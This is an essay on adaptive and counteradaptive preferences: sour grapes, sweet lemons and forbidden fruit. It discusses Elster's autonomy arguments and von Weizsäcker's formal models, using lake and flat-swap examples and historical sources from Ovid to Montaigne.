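# Counteradaptive preferences, forbidden fruit and sweet lemons

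## How limits on choice can change what people want

In a fable credited to Aesop, a fox jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and walks away declaring them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, which is one that has shifted towards what is available without the person intending it. In a related reaction, which psychologists call sweet lemons, people come to value a thing more because they are stuck with it. Limits on choice can also produce counteradaptive preferences, which have shifted away from what is available and towards what is not. The best-known kind is forbidden fruit, where people value a thing more because someone has prohibited or removed it. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied these changes partly to learn how they happen and partly to decide whether wants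 shaped by a limit deserve the same weight as others.

The phrase "sour grapes" comes from a fable whose versions differ in how they describe the grapes and judge the fox. In one English retelling of Aesop's *The Fox and The Grapes*, the grapes are "just ripening", and the moral is that it is easy to despise what you cannot get. In *De vulpe et uva*, by the Roman fabulist Phaedrus, the fox says that the grapes are not ripe yet and that she does not want them sour. Phaedrus aims the story at people who talk down what they cannot do. Jean de La Fontaine, whose seventeenth-century French version opens Elster's chapter, is kinder to the fox. In his version, the grapes look ripe and red, but the fox calls them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this was not better than complaining.

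Each of these foxes criticizes the grapes without tasting them, and none says he has stopped liking grapes in general. A limit can therefore lower a valuation (how good a person thinks an option is) either by changing the person's taste or by distorting their beliefs about the option.

### Four directions of change

Nora swims most summer evenings, either in a lake or in the municipal pool. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. In May, Nora preferred the lake to the pool, so she would have chosen it when both were open. Her feasible set is the set of options she can choose from at a given time. In May it contained the lake, the pool and staying at home. In June the council closed the lake, leaving only the pool and staying at home. She can still rank the lake against the pool, and the closure can raise or lower how much she values either one.

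| | Nora values it less | Nora values it more |
|---|---|---|
| The lake, now closed | Sour grapes: the water was always murky | Forbidden fruit: only the lake will do |
| The pool, still open | The grass is greener elsewhere: the pool has become dull | Sweet lemons: the pool is rather pleasant, really |

Suppose that in May Nora would have given the lake 7 out of 10 and the pool 5. If only one score changes, she could come to rank the pool first because the lake drops to 4 (sour grapes) or because the pool climbs to 8 (sweet lemons). Both shifts count as adaptive. If instead the lake rises to 9 or the pool sinks to 3, the lake's lead grows from two points to four, and the shift is counteradaptive. Asking Nora only which place she prefers would miss these differences, so one has to ask her about each place separately, before and after the closure.

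Sour grapes, in which people devalue an option they can't have, has two counterparts. With forbidden fruit, people value the unavailable option more because it is out of reach. With sweet lemons, they value the available option more, which shifts their ranking in the same direction as sour grapes. Sweet lemons are therefore also adaptive preferences, though this is easy to forget because liking what one has is more agreeable than disparaging what one can't have.

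The two adaptive shifts often occur together. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, point to earlier work on a "psychological immune system", which helps people live with disappointing outcomes by raising the value of what they have and lowering the value of the alternatives. On that account, Nora would come to like the pool more and the lake less at about the same time.

Counteradaptive changes don't always require a ban, either. If a drought had emptied the lake, Nora might still long for it even though nobody had forbidden it. People can also tire of what is readily available when their alternatives haven't changed.

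The same change in how much someone values an option can have different causes. One possible cause is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the motivation to restore a freedom that a person believes they had and sees threatened or removed. Reactance might make Nora want the lake more, but it might instead lead her to write to the council or climb the fence. A newcomer who never thought he was free to swim in the lake has lost no such freedom, so if the closed lake attracts him, the explanation must be something else.

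Rationalization works in the opposite direction. People unintentionally recast an imposed or expected situation in a better light. Kay and colleagues describe people as motivated to bring their preferences into line with their expectations, so rationalization can begin before a restriction takes effect. Nora could start finding fault with the lake in May, when she first hears a rumour that the council means to close it.

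Nora could also reshape her desires deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. She might decide that longing for the lake is spoiling her summer, join a morning class at the pool, and stop walking home past the shore. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something of this kind. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm writes that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through desire, but he reached it by deceiving himself about the grapes. The preface to the 2016 edition also contrasts deliberate change with the fox's, which it attributes to a blind drive that works "behind his back". Nora might be just as content at the pool if her desires had changed the way the fox's did, but she would have had no hand in the change.

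### Three lookalikes

Some changes look like these but have a different explanation, the simplest being learning. If Nora learns from the council's notice that toxic algae have spread through the lake, she will sensibly think less of swimming there. If she would avoid an unfenced lake with the same algae just as much, the information has changed her mind, not the closure. Similarly, she might never have found out how quiet the pool is at seven in the morning without the closure, but the discovery would have pleased her just as much if she had gone there by choice.

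The fox has no such excuse, because failing to reach the grapes tells him only about his jumping. *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, in *Scientific American*, describes a related error. The researchers found that an initial failure can lead people to underestimate how good it would feel to succeed. Failure may well teach people something about their odds, but if it also makes them underestimate the pleasure of success, learning doesn't fully explain the change.

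A limit can also be a clue to quality. Suppose the council reopens the lake to fifty permit holders, and Nora's cousin, who has never seen it, concludes that it must be lovely. The restriction has raised his valuation, as it does with forbidden fruit, but he got there by reasoning that people don't usually ration what nobody wants. If he learns that the council requires permits only to protect nesting birds, his enthusiasm should fade. If it doesn't, and he has no other reason to think the lake is special, forbidden fruit becomes the more likely explanation. A limit can lower someone's opinion of a place in the same way, since councils also fence off places that are dangerous.

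A person can want permission to do something without wanting to do it. Nora's neighbour has not swum in fifteen years, yet he signs the petition to reopen the lake because he thinks the council had no business closing it. He may feel strong reactance, but the ban has not changed how much he values swimming in the lake, and he will stay at home when it reopens. Petitions and angry letters are therefore poor evidence that a ban has made its object more desirable. Use after reopening is better evidence, but it comes late, and some of the desire may have faded by then because the ban is gone.

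In real cases these explanations combine. In one evening, Nora may believe the notice about the algae, suspect the council of exaggerating, resent the fence, and miss the water.

### Early observations

The idea that prohibition feeds desire is very old. The Roman poet Ovid based two love elegies on it in the late first century BC. In *Amores* 2.19 he begs a careless husband to lock his doors, because the affair with the man's wife has become so easy that the poet is losing interest. In *Amores* 3.4 he asks for less guarding, arguing that guards only make a wife want to stray and that "a woman who's free to sin will seldom bother." He compares her to a horse that bolts against the bit but calms down once the reins go slack, and to a sick man who craves whatever the doctor has forbidden.

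William Batstone observes in his notes to the translation that both poems rest on the same argument, though the obstacle excites the lover in 2.19 and the wife in 3.4. A limit on one person can thus change what another wants. The earlier poem also shows the greener-grass effect, since Ovid cares little for what he is allowed to have. The poems should be discounted as testimony because the speaker is a seducer trying to talk a husband into whatever suits him that day. Ovid also moves from forbidden fruit to the inference from scarcity when he says that security measures make a woman seem more valuable, and that a wife with such a devoted husband must have had something to attract him.

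For Ovid, obstacles strengthen a desire that is mostly there already, but Paul, writing to the Christians of Rome in the following century, made the more radical claim that prohibition produces the desire. In Romans 7:7–8 he writes that he would not have known what it is to covet if the law had not said "You shall not covet", and that sin took its opportunity through that commandment and "produced in me all kinds of covetousness". Apart from the law, he writes, sin lies dead.

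In *Rom 7,7-25 and the Impotence of the Law*, the biblical scholar Stefano Romanello (2003) argues that Paul's concern is that the law, though good, has no power to defeat sin. Romanello agrees that in these verses the law awakens the desire it forbids. But Paul passes quickly over how it does so, and Romanello holds that Paul does not direct attention to the pull of forbidden things.

Augustine, a North African bishop writing around 400, discusses this passage of Paul in *A Treatise on the Spirit and the Letter*. He says that what people covet becomes more pleasant "in some strange way" when it is forbidden, and he compares desire to running water that pushes harder against an obstruction and comes down in greater volume once it breaks through. The comparison implies that prohibition strengthens a desire that already exists.

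In *The Confessions*, Augustine recalls how, in his sixteenth year, he and some friends stripped a neighbouring pear tree late at night. They ate a few of the pears and threw the rest to the pigs. He had better pears at home. They enjoyed the act itself, "all the more because it was not permitted". This is not forbidden fruit in the strict sense, because the ban had not raised the value of the pears.

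Augustine's theft of the pears is closer to the case of Nora's neighbour, who cares about the permission and not about the lake. But permission would satisfy the neighbour, whereas it would have ruined the evening for Augustine. He suspects himself of wanting a sham liberty, the feeling of doing with impunity what he had no right to do. He also admits that he would never have stolen the pears alone, so it is unclear how much of the pleasure came from the ban and how much from the company.

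Michel de Montaigne collected much of this material in a sixteenth-century essay, which John Florio translated in 1603 as *That our desires are encreased by difficultie*. He quotes Ovid repeatedly and agrees that forbidding a thing is "the readie way to make us long for it". He adds that people get bored with whatever comes easily, and gives examples in which nothing is forbidden. People around Ancona, who live near the shrine of Loreto, prefer to make their pilgrimages to Saint James in Galicia, while Galicians go to Loreto. Cato tired of his wife during their marriage and wanted her back after she had become another man's wife.

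Montaigne also thought that his contemporaries had strengthened constraint in marriage but weakened affection by removing every means of dissolving it. The Romans, he wrote, had been free to divorce, and for five hundred years nobody did. If he is right, sweet lemons should be very rare in marriages that people cannot leave. He left his own house unguarded through some thirty years of civil war, and it survived while well-defended houses fell. He suspected that the guards had drawn the attackers. Perhaps they had, but owners who expected an attack had the most reason to post guards, and a house worth guarding was presumably worth robbing. His examples show that the pattern was familiar to an observant man, but they cannot rule out other explanations for what he saw.

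### The question of autonomy

Elster's interest in the fox came from a problem in utilitarian theory, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, keeping him away from them does him no harm by that measure. But Elster points out that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get any. The 2016 preface considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Any policy would then satisfy them, so the theory could not be used to choose between policies. Perfectly counteradaptive preferences would be no better as a guide, because people would want whichever of the lake and the pool the council didn't open.

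If the council surveys its swimmers in September to find out whether the closure was a mistake, the closure itself will have affected their answers. If Nora, like the fox, now cares less about what she can't have, her answers will suggest that she lost very little. If the fence has made her want to swim there more, they will suggest that she lost more than she would have predicted in May.

The problem of what to count also raises the question of whether these preferences are the person's own. A preference is autonomous in this sense when it is the person's own and not the product of an irrelevant influence, but philosophers disagree about which influences are irrelevant. Nora wants the lake more in July than she did in May, although the water is the same and she has learned nothing new about it. One might say that the council is shaping her preference just as the height of the vine shaped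 the fox's, but in the opposite direction. One might also say that someone who goes on wanting what others have taken from her is thinking for herself in a way the fox is not. Her fondness for the pool may not be autonomous either, if she acquired it only because the council had left her nowhere else to swim.

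## Elster on wanting what one cannot have

Elster wrote at length about the fox but only briefly about counteradaptive preferences, for which the index to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* lists just two pages. He had first set out the idea in a 1982 essay, also called *Sour grapes*, which he reworked into the book's third chapter. His example is a person who prefers London while living in Paris but prefers Paris once he has moved to London. Elster treats this as the reverse of the fox's case, though in both the feasible set shapes what the person wants.

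The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin objected in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) that the example doesn't fit the description. He pointed out that the man can leave either city for the other, so his feasible set is the same in both and only his current situation differs. The fox can't reach the grapes at all. Mongin thought the true counterpart was the proverb about the grass on the other side of the fence, presumably because a fence keeps people out.

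Elster saw the distinction between not having something and being unable to have it, but thought it merely conceptual. He argued that living in Paris is a bundle of many possible Parisian lives, and that a person can choose among them only while he is there. This argument may work for someone who can't easily move, but it is weak for a man who already has a train ticket. He is restless, whereas Nora is barred from swimming in the lake however much she wants to. Elster's remarks move between the two kinds of case, and some of them are much more convincing about restlessness than about bans.

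### A want that access would end

Suppose someone wants to taste a fruit only because it is forbidden. In the 1982 essay, Elster asks whether keeping the fruit from him is a loss of welfare, and whether letting him have it would be a gain if he then lost his taste for it.

These questions are awkward for any theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if and only if its content is realized, whether or not the person knows it or feels fulfilled. Nora's preference for a swim in the lake is satisfied when she swims in the lake. Her brother, however, preferred the pool in May, giving it 5 out of 10 and the lake 4. The fence alone has raised his rating of the lake to 8. If the council takes the fence down, that rating drops back to 4 and he stays at the pool. He can't satisfy his preference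 for the lake because he has it only while the fence keeps him out.

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster calls preferences for what one cannot have "baffling" for social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group ranking. In that theory, the point of respecting a preference is to give it a chance of being satisfied, but respecting this kind would ensure that it never was.

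How much of the puzzle remains depends on the information a theory allows. Ordinal utilitarianism uses only people's rankings. The closure is a loss to the brother by his ranking in July but not by his ranking after the reopening, and the theory provides no basis for preferring one ranking to the other. Elster took this as a sign that the theory was inadequate.

Cardinal utilitarianism, which adds up amounts of satisfaction, can do better because it can compare what people get before a change, valued by their old tastes, with what they get afterwards, valued by their new ones. Mongin notes that this needs far less information than Elster's approach, in which people must value situations they have never been in. The brother gets 5 at the pool both before and after the reopening, so he gains nothing. Nora's score for the lake rose from 7 to 9 when it closed and falls back to 7 when it opens.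 She therefore goes from 5 at the pool to 7 at the lake, a gain of two points, which is half of what the council would have expected from her July scores.

That is a fairly sensible answer to Elster's questions, and it suggests that people excluded from something lose only what they would have got from it once allowed it. But it leaves out the discomfort of wanting. If the brother spends July moping at the fence, the reopening will relieve him even if he never swims. A holiday that made him forget the lake would relieve him just as well, because access helps him only by ending the want.

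### Irrelevant causes

Even if the sums are correct, they leave out where a want came from, which Elster considers the deeper problem. But he admits that he can't define autonomous preferences in positive terms, and that describing them as preferences without irrelevant causes is "singularly unhelpful".

To improve on this, Elster first compares autonomy in desires to judgment in beliefs. People with good judgment can take in a mass of vague evidence without giving any part of it undue weight. He then lists some irrelevant causal processes in pairs. Adaptive and counteradaptive preferences respond to what is possible, while conformity and anti-conformity respond to what other people do. The last pair, an obsession with novelty and an equally unreasonable resistance to it, responds to what the person has been doing. In each pair, one process draws preferences towards the reference point and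 the other drives them as far from it as possible.

An anti-conformist's preferences depend on the crowd's, though he may think of himself as independent. Anyone who knows what the crowd likes can predict what he likes, and if the crowd changed its mind, he would have to change his too. The brother's preference depends on the council's decisions in the same way. If the council had closed the pool and left the lake open, he would presumably be pining for the pool. Elster concludes that in all these cases the change comes from outside the person and so detracts from his autonomy.

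That conclusion is too broad. The notice about toxic algae also came from outside Nora, and she was right to let it change her mind. Elster holds that ethics requires people to revise their preferences by learning. So an outside source is a fault only if it is also irrelevant, and a list of examples doesn't settle what makes a cause irrelevant. Elster doesn't claim that it does, and he says in *Sour grapes* that he can't confidently call a want autonomous just because none of the mechanisms he knows of produced it.

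Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), rejects one of the entries on Elster's list, denying that adapting to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality. If he is right, the counteradaptive entry needs a separate defence, because Elster included it mainly as the opposite of the fox's sour grapes.

Elster distinguishes a lack of autonomy from a lack of moral worth. Autonomy depends on how a preference came about, while moral worth depends on what the preference is for. By "conformity" he means that an urge to resemble others has produced the desire, and by "conformism" that resembling others is what the person wants. A person can have one without the other. Elster cites the historian Theodore Zeldin's remark that French peasants gained prestige by keeping to tradition, so that a non-conformist's son might be expected to follow his family's custom and become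 a non-conformist too.

The same distinction applies to bans. The ban causes the brother to want to swim. Augustine, who stole pears he didn't need, wanted to do something forbidden, so the ban was part of what he wanted. Elster sees no way to rule out in advance that someone could be autonomously spiteful, and by the same reasoning a person might autonomously want to break rules. If that is a failing, it is a moral one, and it wouldn't show that the ban had shaped the person's tastes.

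### Wealth and wisdom as by-products

Elster also uses counteradaptive preferences to argue that a drive like the fox's differs from a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire, which moves people who plan their own characters. He argues that no one could choose to have counteradaptive preferences, because he would then always want whatever he lacked. Only "some kind of perverse drive" can explain them, and Elster thinks it is more accurate to say that the person is controlled by this drive than that he has it.

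Elster grants that restlessness can be useful. The man who keeps moving between Paris and London will learn two languages and meet many people. In a footnote to the essay, Elster allows that counteradaptive preferences may be adaptive "in some larger sense", because a moving target gives people an incentive. In the book, *Sour Grapes*, he accepts that restlessness can bring wealth or wisdom, but only as a by-product that nobody can plan for.

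The remark relies on Elster's idea of states that are essentially by-products, which people can reach only as a side effect of doing something else. Sleep and spontaneity are standard examples, since people who try hard to be spontaneous fail. The restless man moves because London really does look better to him from Paris. If he instead decided to cultivate restlessness to become wise, he would know that London appealed to him because he was in Paris, and it would probably lose its appeal. He could still travel to learn, but he would be following a plan and could stop once he had learned enough.

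This is plausible for wisdom and less so for wealth, which people plan for all the time. But they can't easily plan to acquire the drive as a means to wealth. Another person might do the planning for them, as when a sales manager raises the target each time someone meets it. Elster would probably be sceptical, because he argues in the essay that rulers can produce convenient beliefs and values in their subjects only so long as they aren't trying to. But the salesman can know what the manager is doing and still chase the next target, so the point about self-defeating plans is weaker when one person plans and another wants.

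### Whether these preferences trouble ethics less

Elster raises the puzzle but then plays it down. He says that counteradaptive preferences are less of a problem for ethics than the fox's, because they don't set autonomy against welfare. In the essay he denies that there is "any conflict" between the two, while in the book he denies only "a comparable conflict". The change matters because the stronger claim is false and the weaker one is at least arguable.

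The comparison is with Elster's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which he imagines a pre-industrial society whose members prefer their own way of life to any industrial one. After industry arrives, they prefer industrial life to the old life, but their first choice is a further state in which more people enjoy the benefits. They can't have that state, and wanting it makes them less satisfied than they were at the start. A cardinal utilitarian would have to recommend the old society. Elster refuses because he thinks the change released people from adaptive preferences, and he holds that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction.

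Release from a counteradaptive preference, by contrast, should improve both. Elster's illustration comes from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who described a person so keen on novelty that he accepts a series of ruinous exchanges. In Elster's numerical version the person holds two goods and counts any exchange as an improvement if it gives him more of the good he has least of. His holdings go as follows:

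| | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| After one exchange | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After two | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| After three | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each exchange increases his holding of the scarcer good by half and reduces his holding of the other by two thirds. After every two exchanges he has half as much of each good as before, even though he welcomed both exchanges. Curing him of this preference would make him freer and better off.

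But nobody has forbidden this man anything. He resembles the restless Parisian, and to explain why release is good on both counts, Elster cites a "perverse drive for novelty and change", which he listed separately in 1986. So the example supports his claim about restlessness, but the claim about bans needs testing on cases that involve a ban.

It holds for Nora's brother. If the fence stops affecting him, his score for the lake falls to 4, his score for the pool stays at 5, and he is content where he is. It holds less well for Nora, whose score for the lake would return to 7. She would be less frustrated, but she would still prefer the lake, and only the council could do anything about that. If her score kept falling until it reached 4, she would be as content as her brother, and a council that looked only at contentment would think she was cured, but she would have exchanged a counteradaptive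 preference for sour grapes.

Elster's own signs of autonomy are little help in telling these changes apart, because he designed them to detect sour grapes. He reasons that the further people's wants go beyond their feasible set, the less likely it is that the set has shaped them. By that standard the brother in July would count as highly autonomous, although his want goes beyond the feasible set because the set has shaped it. The same doubt applies to Elster's central example, the Industrial Revolution. People who want a fairer industrial society may have escaped adaptation, or they may want it partly because it is out of reach. Mongin observed that Elster's criteria also conflict in this example. The new wants pass one test, since the best state is out of reach, but fail another, tentative one, which rules out complete reversals of preference.

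The claim is harder still to defend when the forbidden thing is harmful. Suppose the algae are real, and the brother would stop longing to swim in the lake only after he had done so a few times. The council can leave the fence up, so that he keeps a frustrated desire that isn't his own, or take it down and let him get ill. An addictive drug is a worse case, because using it may replace the forbidden-fruit desire with an addiction, and access would then improve neither his autonomy nor his health. Elster could reply that he meant releasing someone from the desire, not satisfying it, and that talking candidly with the brother about the algae might be enough to release him. That is a fair reply when talking works, but if only access would end the desire, autonomy and welfare do conflict, even though the algae cause the harm, not his greater autonomy.

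Losing a counteradaptive preference can also make someone worse off. If the brother climbs the fence once a week and enjoys at 8 a swim that would otherwise be worth 4 to him, he will lose a good deal of pleasure when the forbidden-fruit effect goes. Elster also believes that happiness requires some unsatisfied wants. He quotes Bertrand Russell in support, and agrees with Leibniz that a certain restlessness is essential to happiness. He would like people to set their wants a little ahead of their means by deliberate character planning, but he says that such planning is relatively rare. For someone who doesn't do it, a counteradaptive drive may keep his wants ahead of his means, and a cure could leave him more autonomous but less happy.

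The same goes for the wealth and wisdom that restlessness can bring. Since nobody could have planned for them, they are no reason to take up restlessness, even if anyone could. But a person who settles down can still be worse off without them. Elster's industrial workers became less content because they had become freer, and in these cases the person who settles down would too.

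## Formal models of preferences that turn against the available option

One of Elster's tests of autonomy, which he offers only tentatively, can be stated formally. Suppose a person ranks the same options twice, once when her feasible set is S and once when it is T. She fails the test if she strictly prefers some option x to another option y under S but strictly prefers y to x under T. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference.

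### Two tenants and two flats

Leo and Ines are tenants. Both would give flat A 10 points and flat B 9 if their current flat made no difference to them. But Leo adds 3 points to whichever flat he lacks, and Ines adds 3 to whichever flat she has. Their leases keep them in their current flats until somebody offers a swap. A point is worth the same fixed sum of money to both.

While Leo lives in flat A, he values it at 10 and flat B at 12, so he would pay up to 2 to swap. Once he is in B, he values it at 9 and A at 13, so he would pay up to 4 to swap back. A trader who charges him the most he will pay takes 6 from him per round and returns him to A. Ines prefers whichever flat she is in, so she stays put.

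| | Living in A | Living in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, shift of 3 | A 10, B 12 | A 13, B 9 |
| Ines, shift of 3 | A 13, B 9 | A 10, B 12 |
| Leo, shift of 1 | A 10, B 10 | A 11, B 9 |
| Ines, shift of 1 | A 11, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

With a shift of 3, both tenants fail Elster's test because each ranks A first in one flat and B first in the other. With a shift of 1, both pass because each prefers A in one flat and is indifferent between A and B in the other, so neither tenant's preference reverses. The test's result therefore depends on the size of the shift and not on its direction.

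The test is a rough measure even of the size of a shift, because a reversal also depends on how close the options were to begin with. If A were worth 14 and B 9, a shift of 3 would not change their ranking. Nora would also fail the test if the notice about toxic algae led her to rank the pool above the lake, even though she would only be responding to new information.

A trader could tell Leo from Ines even when the shift is small. With a shift of 1, Leo won't pay to leave A, but he will accept a token sum to leave and then pay up to 2 to return. Ines would want 2 to leave A and a token sum to return. In general, with a shift of d, the trader can take up to 2d from Leo in a round trip but would have to pay Ines at least 2d for the same trip.

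### Preferences that depend on past consumption

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, from whom Elster took his example of ruinous exchanges, built a theory on this difference. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) argues that if the economy also changes those preferences, the standard depends on the thing being judged. He thinks preferences can still serve as the standard if one knows how they change.

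In his model, a person's preferences depend on what she has consumed. A basket lists the amount of each good she consumes. If she keeps consuming basket x, her tastes settle into what he calls the preferences induced by x. In the simplest version, this takes one period, so yesterday's basket induces today's tastes.

Von Weizsäcker defines preferences as adaptive if a person who is used to x and prefers y to x will still prefer y once she is used to y. Likewise, if she likes y at least as much as x while used to x, she must still do so once she is used to y. His example is a Berliner who would rather live in Paris and who, after moving there, prefers Paris all the more. Elster's restless man, by contrast, prefers London only until he lives there.

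Ines meets the definition, and so does someone whose tastes never change, so von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" more broadly than Elster does. Leo fails it with a shift of 3. If money counts as one of the goods, he fails it with any shift, however small, because some sum would always make him take B when he has A, and want A back when he has B and the money. This definition distinguishes the direction of a preference shift, which Elster's test does not.

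In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) called the opposite pattern "anti-adaptive". A person with such preferences values what she has less than she would if she were used to something else. He describes her as someone who sees change as an advantage in itself.

### Improvements that go in a circle

In an improving sequence of baskets, the person prefers each basket to the previous one, judging by the tastes that the previous one induced. When Leo swaps A for B and then B for A, he completes an improving sequence that ends where it began. Although Leo welcomed every step, von Weizsäcker doesn't accept this as progress. His main results connect such circles to the direction in which tastes change.

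He proves that if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence can return to its starting point, provided that they also meet these conditions:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not overturn a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: more of every good is always better.
- Regularity: an indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally. If two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, the curves meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker adds that if a person can improve by going from x to z by way of y, she can also do so by way of some blend of x and z.

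He also proves a converse. Suppose preferences are continuous and non-satiated, no improving sequence is circular, and what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then preferences must be adaptive. There is also a fixed function V, which looks like an ordinary utility function, such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y.

Von Weizsäcker uses the example of a person who can consume only three baskets, here called P, Q and R, to show that the extra conditions matter.

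| Basket she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| P | Q, P, R |
| Q | R, Q, P |
| R | P, R, Q |

These preferences are adaptive. For example, she prefers Q to P when she is used to P, and still does when she is used to Q. Yet she will gladly move from P to Q, from Q to R, and from R back to P, so adaptive preferences alone don't rule out cycles.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for cases in which utility can be compared across different tastes. In it, U(y | x) is how well off a person is with y when she is used to x. The proof assumes that she gets the most out of any basket when she is used to it, so U(y | y) is at least as great as U(y | x). If she regards a move from x to y as an improvement, U(y | x) is greater than U(x | x), and so U(y | y) is also greater than U(x | x). Every step of an improving sequence therefore raises the value of the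 current basket to someone used to it, so the sequence can't return to the basket where it started. Leo's preferences break the assumption, since A is worth 13 to him when he is used to B and only 10 when he is used to A.

The same reasoning gives a way to compare Ines's two flats, although she refuses to leave either of them. Von Weizsäcker suggests asking whether a person could get from one option to the other by small steps, each of which she would welcome. Suppose Ines can divide her week between the flats. If she moves entirely from B to A, she gains 1 point for the better flat but loses 3 to unfamiliarity, so she refuses. If the loss from unfamiliarity grows with the square of the change, she gains 1/4 of a point by moving a quarter of her week and loses only 3/16, so she accepts. Once she is used to the change, she accepts another quarter, and after four such steps she lives in A.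 No series of welcome steps leads back, because she loses points with every step towards B even before counting the unfamiliarity, so A is the better flat in von Weizsäcker's sense.

He relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom to judge welfare from such paths. It holds that people would rather follow an improving sequence than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way, as long as they expect not to end up back at the start.

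### Habits, variety and limits

If preferences are adaptive, a person who consumed more of a good yesterday will want more of it today at the same prices and budget. A price cut then has a bigger effect in the long run than at first, because people buy more of the cheaper good and grow to like it. In von Weizsäcker's two-good example, habit can raise the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a person replaces one good with the other, from 0.5 to 1. With anti-adaptive preferences, the initial change in demand would partly reverse. He cites research on consumer demand that supports habit formation.

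People like variety, and someone who has eaten meat for several days may want fish. Von Weizsäcker replies that this is compatible even with fixed tastes if one measures consumption over periods long enough to include both. That is reasonable for dinners, but one could use the same argument to explain away much of the evidence against him. If one measures over a decade, Elster's restless man likes both cities. It is hard to say what would count as an anti-adaptive preference unless one fixes the length of the period in advance.

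A more serious difficulty in applying the model to bans is that preferences in it depend on past consumption rather than feasibility. Von Weizsäcker sees a close relation between his adaptive preferences and Elster's, but a ban can change what is feasible without changing what someone has consumed. Nora's brother swam in the pool both before and after the council fenced off the lake. The fence changed his options but not his consumption, so the model can't account for his new longing for the lake.

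A person who grows fond of her usual breakfast has adaptive preferences in von Weizsäcker's sense even if she could have had anything on the menu. Adapting to what one consumes coincides with adapting to limited options when the limits determine what people consume, as a lease does for tenants. Von Weizsäcker recalls that Prussian kings went to some trouble to make their subjects eat potatoes, and that the subjects later preferred potatoes when they had a choice.

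Anti-adaptive preferences model restlessness, which Mongin distinguished from wanting what is out of reach. Modeling forbidden fruit would require tastes that depend on the feasible set instead of the consumption basket, and von Weizsäcker's theorems wouldn't automatically apply to such tastes.

### Whether anti-adaptive preferences could survive

Von Weizsäcker (2012) thinks that anti-adaptive preferences are rare because they make people easy to exploit. In his British Academy lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, he imagines selling his piano for €500. Once it is gone, he comes to value it at €700 and buys it back at that price. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he started, although he welcomed each step. Without the gift, he has lost €200 to whoever traded with him. He argues that if most people were like this, a class of traders would make a living from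 them.

He expects people who keep losing money to notice eventually and change. Over a much longer time, natural selection would work against those who didn't, because being exploited would lower their chances of survival. In his sketch of the evolutionary process, survival value is low for anti-adaptive preferences, higher for moderately adaptive ones, and low again for extremely adaptive ones.

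The argument is strongest against people like Leo, who keep wanting the other flat while they negotiate for it. It is weaker against forbidden-fruit preferences, since an offer of access may end the desire before the person has paid anything. Sellers who ration a product have to complete the sale before its appeal wears off.

Adaptive people can be exploited too, though not by moving them in circles. Ines would leave B for A as soon as she could if she had no attachment to her current flat, but her attachment lets her landlord in B raise the rent by almost 2 before she wants to move. Von Weizsäcker himself observes that people grow more attached to a product after deciding that it was a good buy, and that marketers take advantage of this. Which weakness costs people more is an empirical question that his thought experiment can't settle.

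He also points out that parents make children practise the piano in the hope that they will enjoy playing as adults. If preferences were anti-adaptive, adults who could play would dislike it, and only those who couldn't would want to. This is good evidence that not all preferences are anti-adaptive, but some still could be. A person might love the piano she grew up with and be bored by every town she has lived in.

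### Vanberg's objections

von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, published a comment on the article in the same year. He describes its case as an "indirect proof": if preferences were anti-adaptive, human conduct would be completely unpredictable, but conduct is fairly predictable and institutions are fairly stable, so preferences must be adaptive.

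Vanberg questions the facts, arguing that much of what people do is unpredictable and that institutions change all the time. The theory is compatible with such change, at least in the short run, and may predict only that change won't be circular. He also objects that the proof considers just two possibilities. Showing that preferences aren't anti-adaptive would establish that they are adaptive only if no other theory of behaviour allowed for some predictability.

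Anti-adaptive preferences can make a person poorer even when his choices are entirely predictable. Anyone who knows Leo's scores, for example, can predict that he will move from A to B and back for as long as someone offers him the swap.

Vanberg nevertheless accepts that adaptive preferences capture something important about people, who often value what they are used to. According to the publisher's description of a later book, von Weizsäcker's *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), many experimental findings contradict fixed preferences and are consistent with adaptive ones. This consistency is only weak support for adaptive preferences, because some of the findings might fit other theories as well.

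Vanberg is more doubtful about the Improvement Axiom. He finds it plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. A smoker may prefer each step to the one before, yet a person who could see the whole path in advance might refuse to start. Vanberg adds that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, because it has people choose between whole sequences of baskets instead of between single baskets, as they do elsewhere in the model.

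His last worry is coercion. If A is truly better for Ines than B, a welfare economist might recommend moving her there at once, even though she would refuse. She would be 2 points worse off on the day of the move and 1 point better off once she was used to it. In his lecture, von Weizsäcker suggests that help could sometimes benefit people stuck in an inferior position, but he thinks there are limits to what a government can do.

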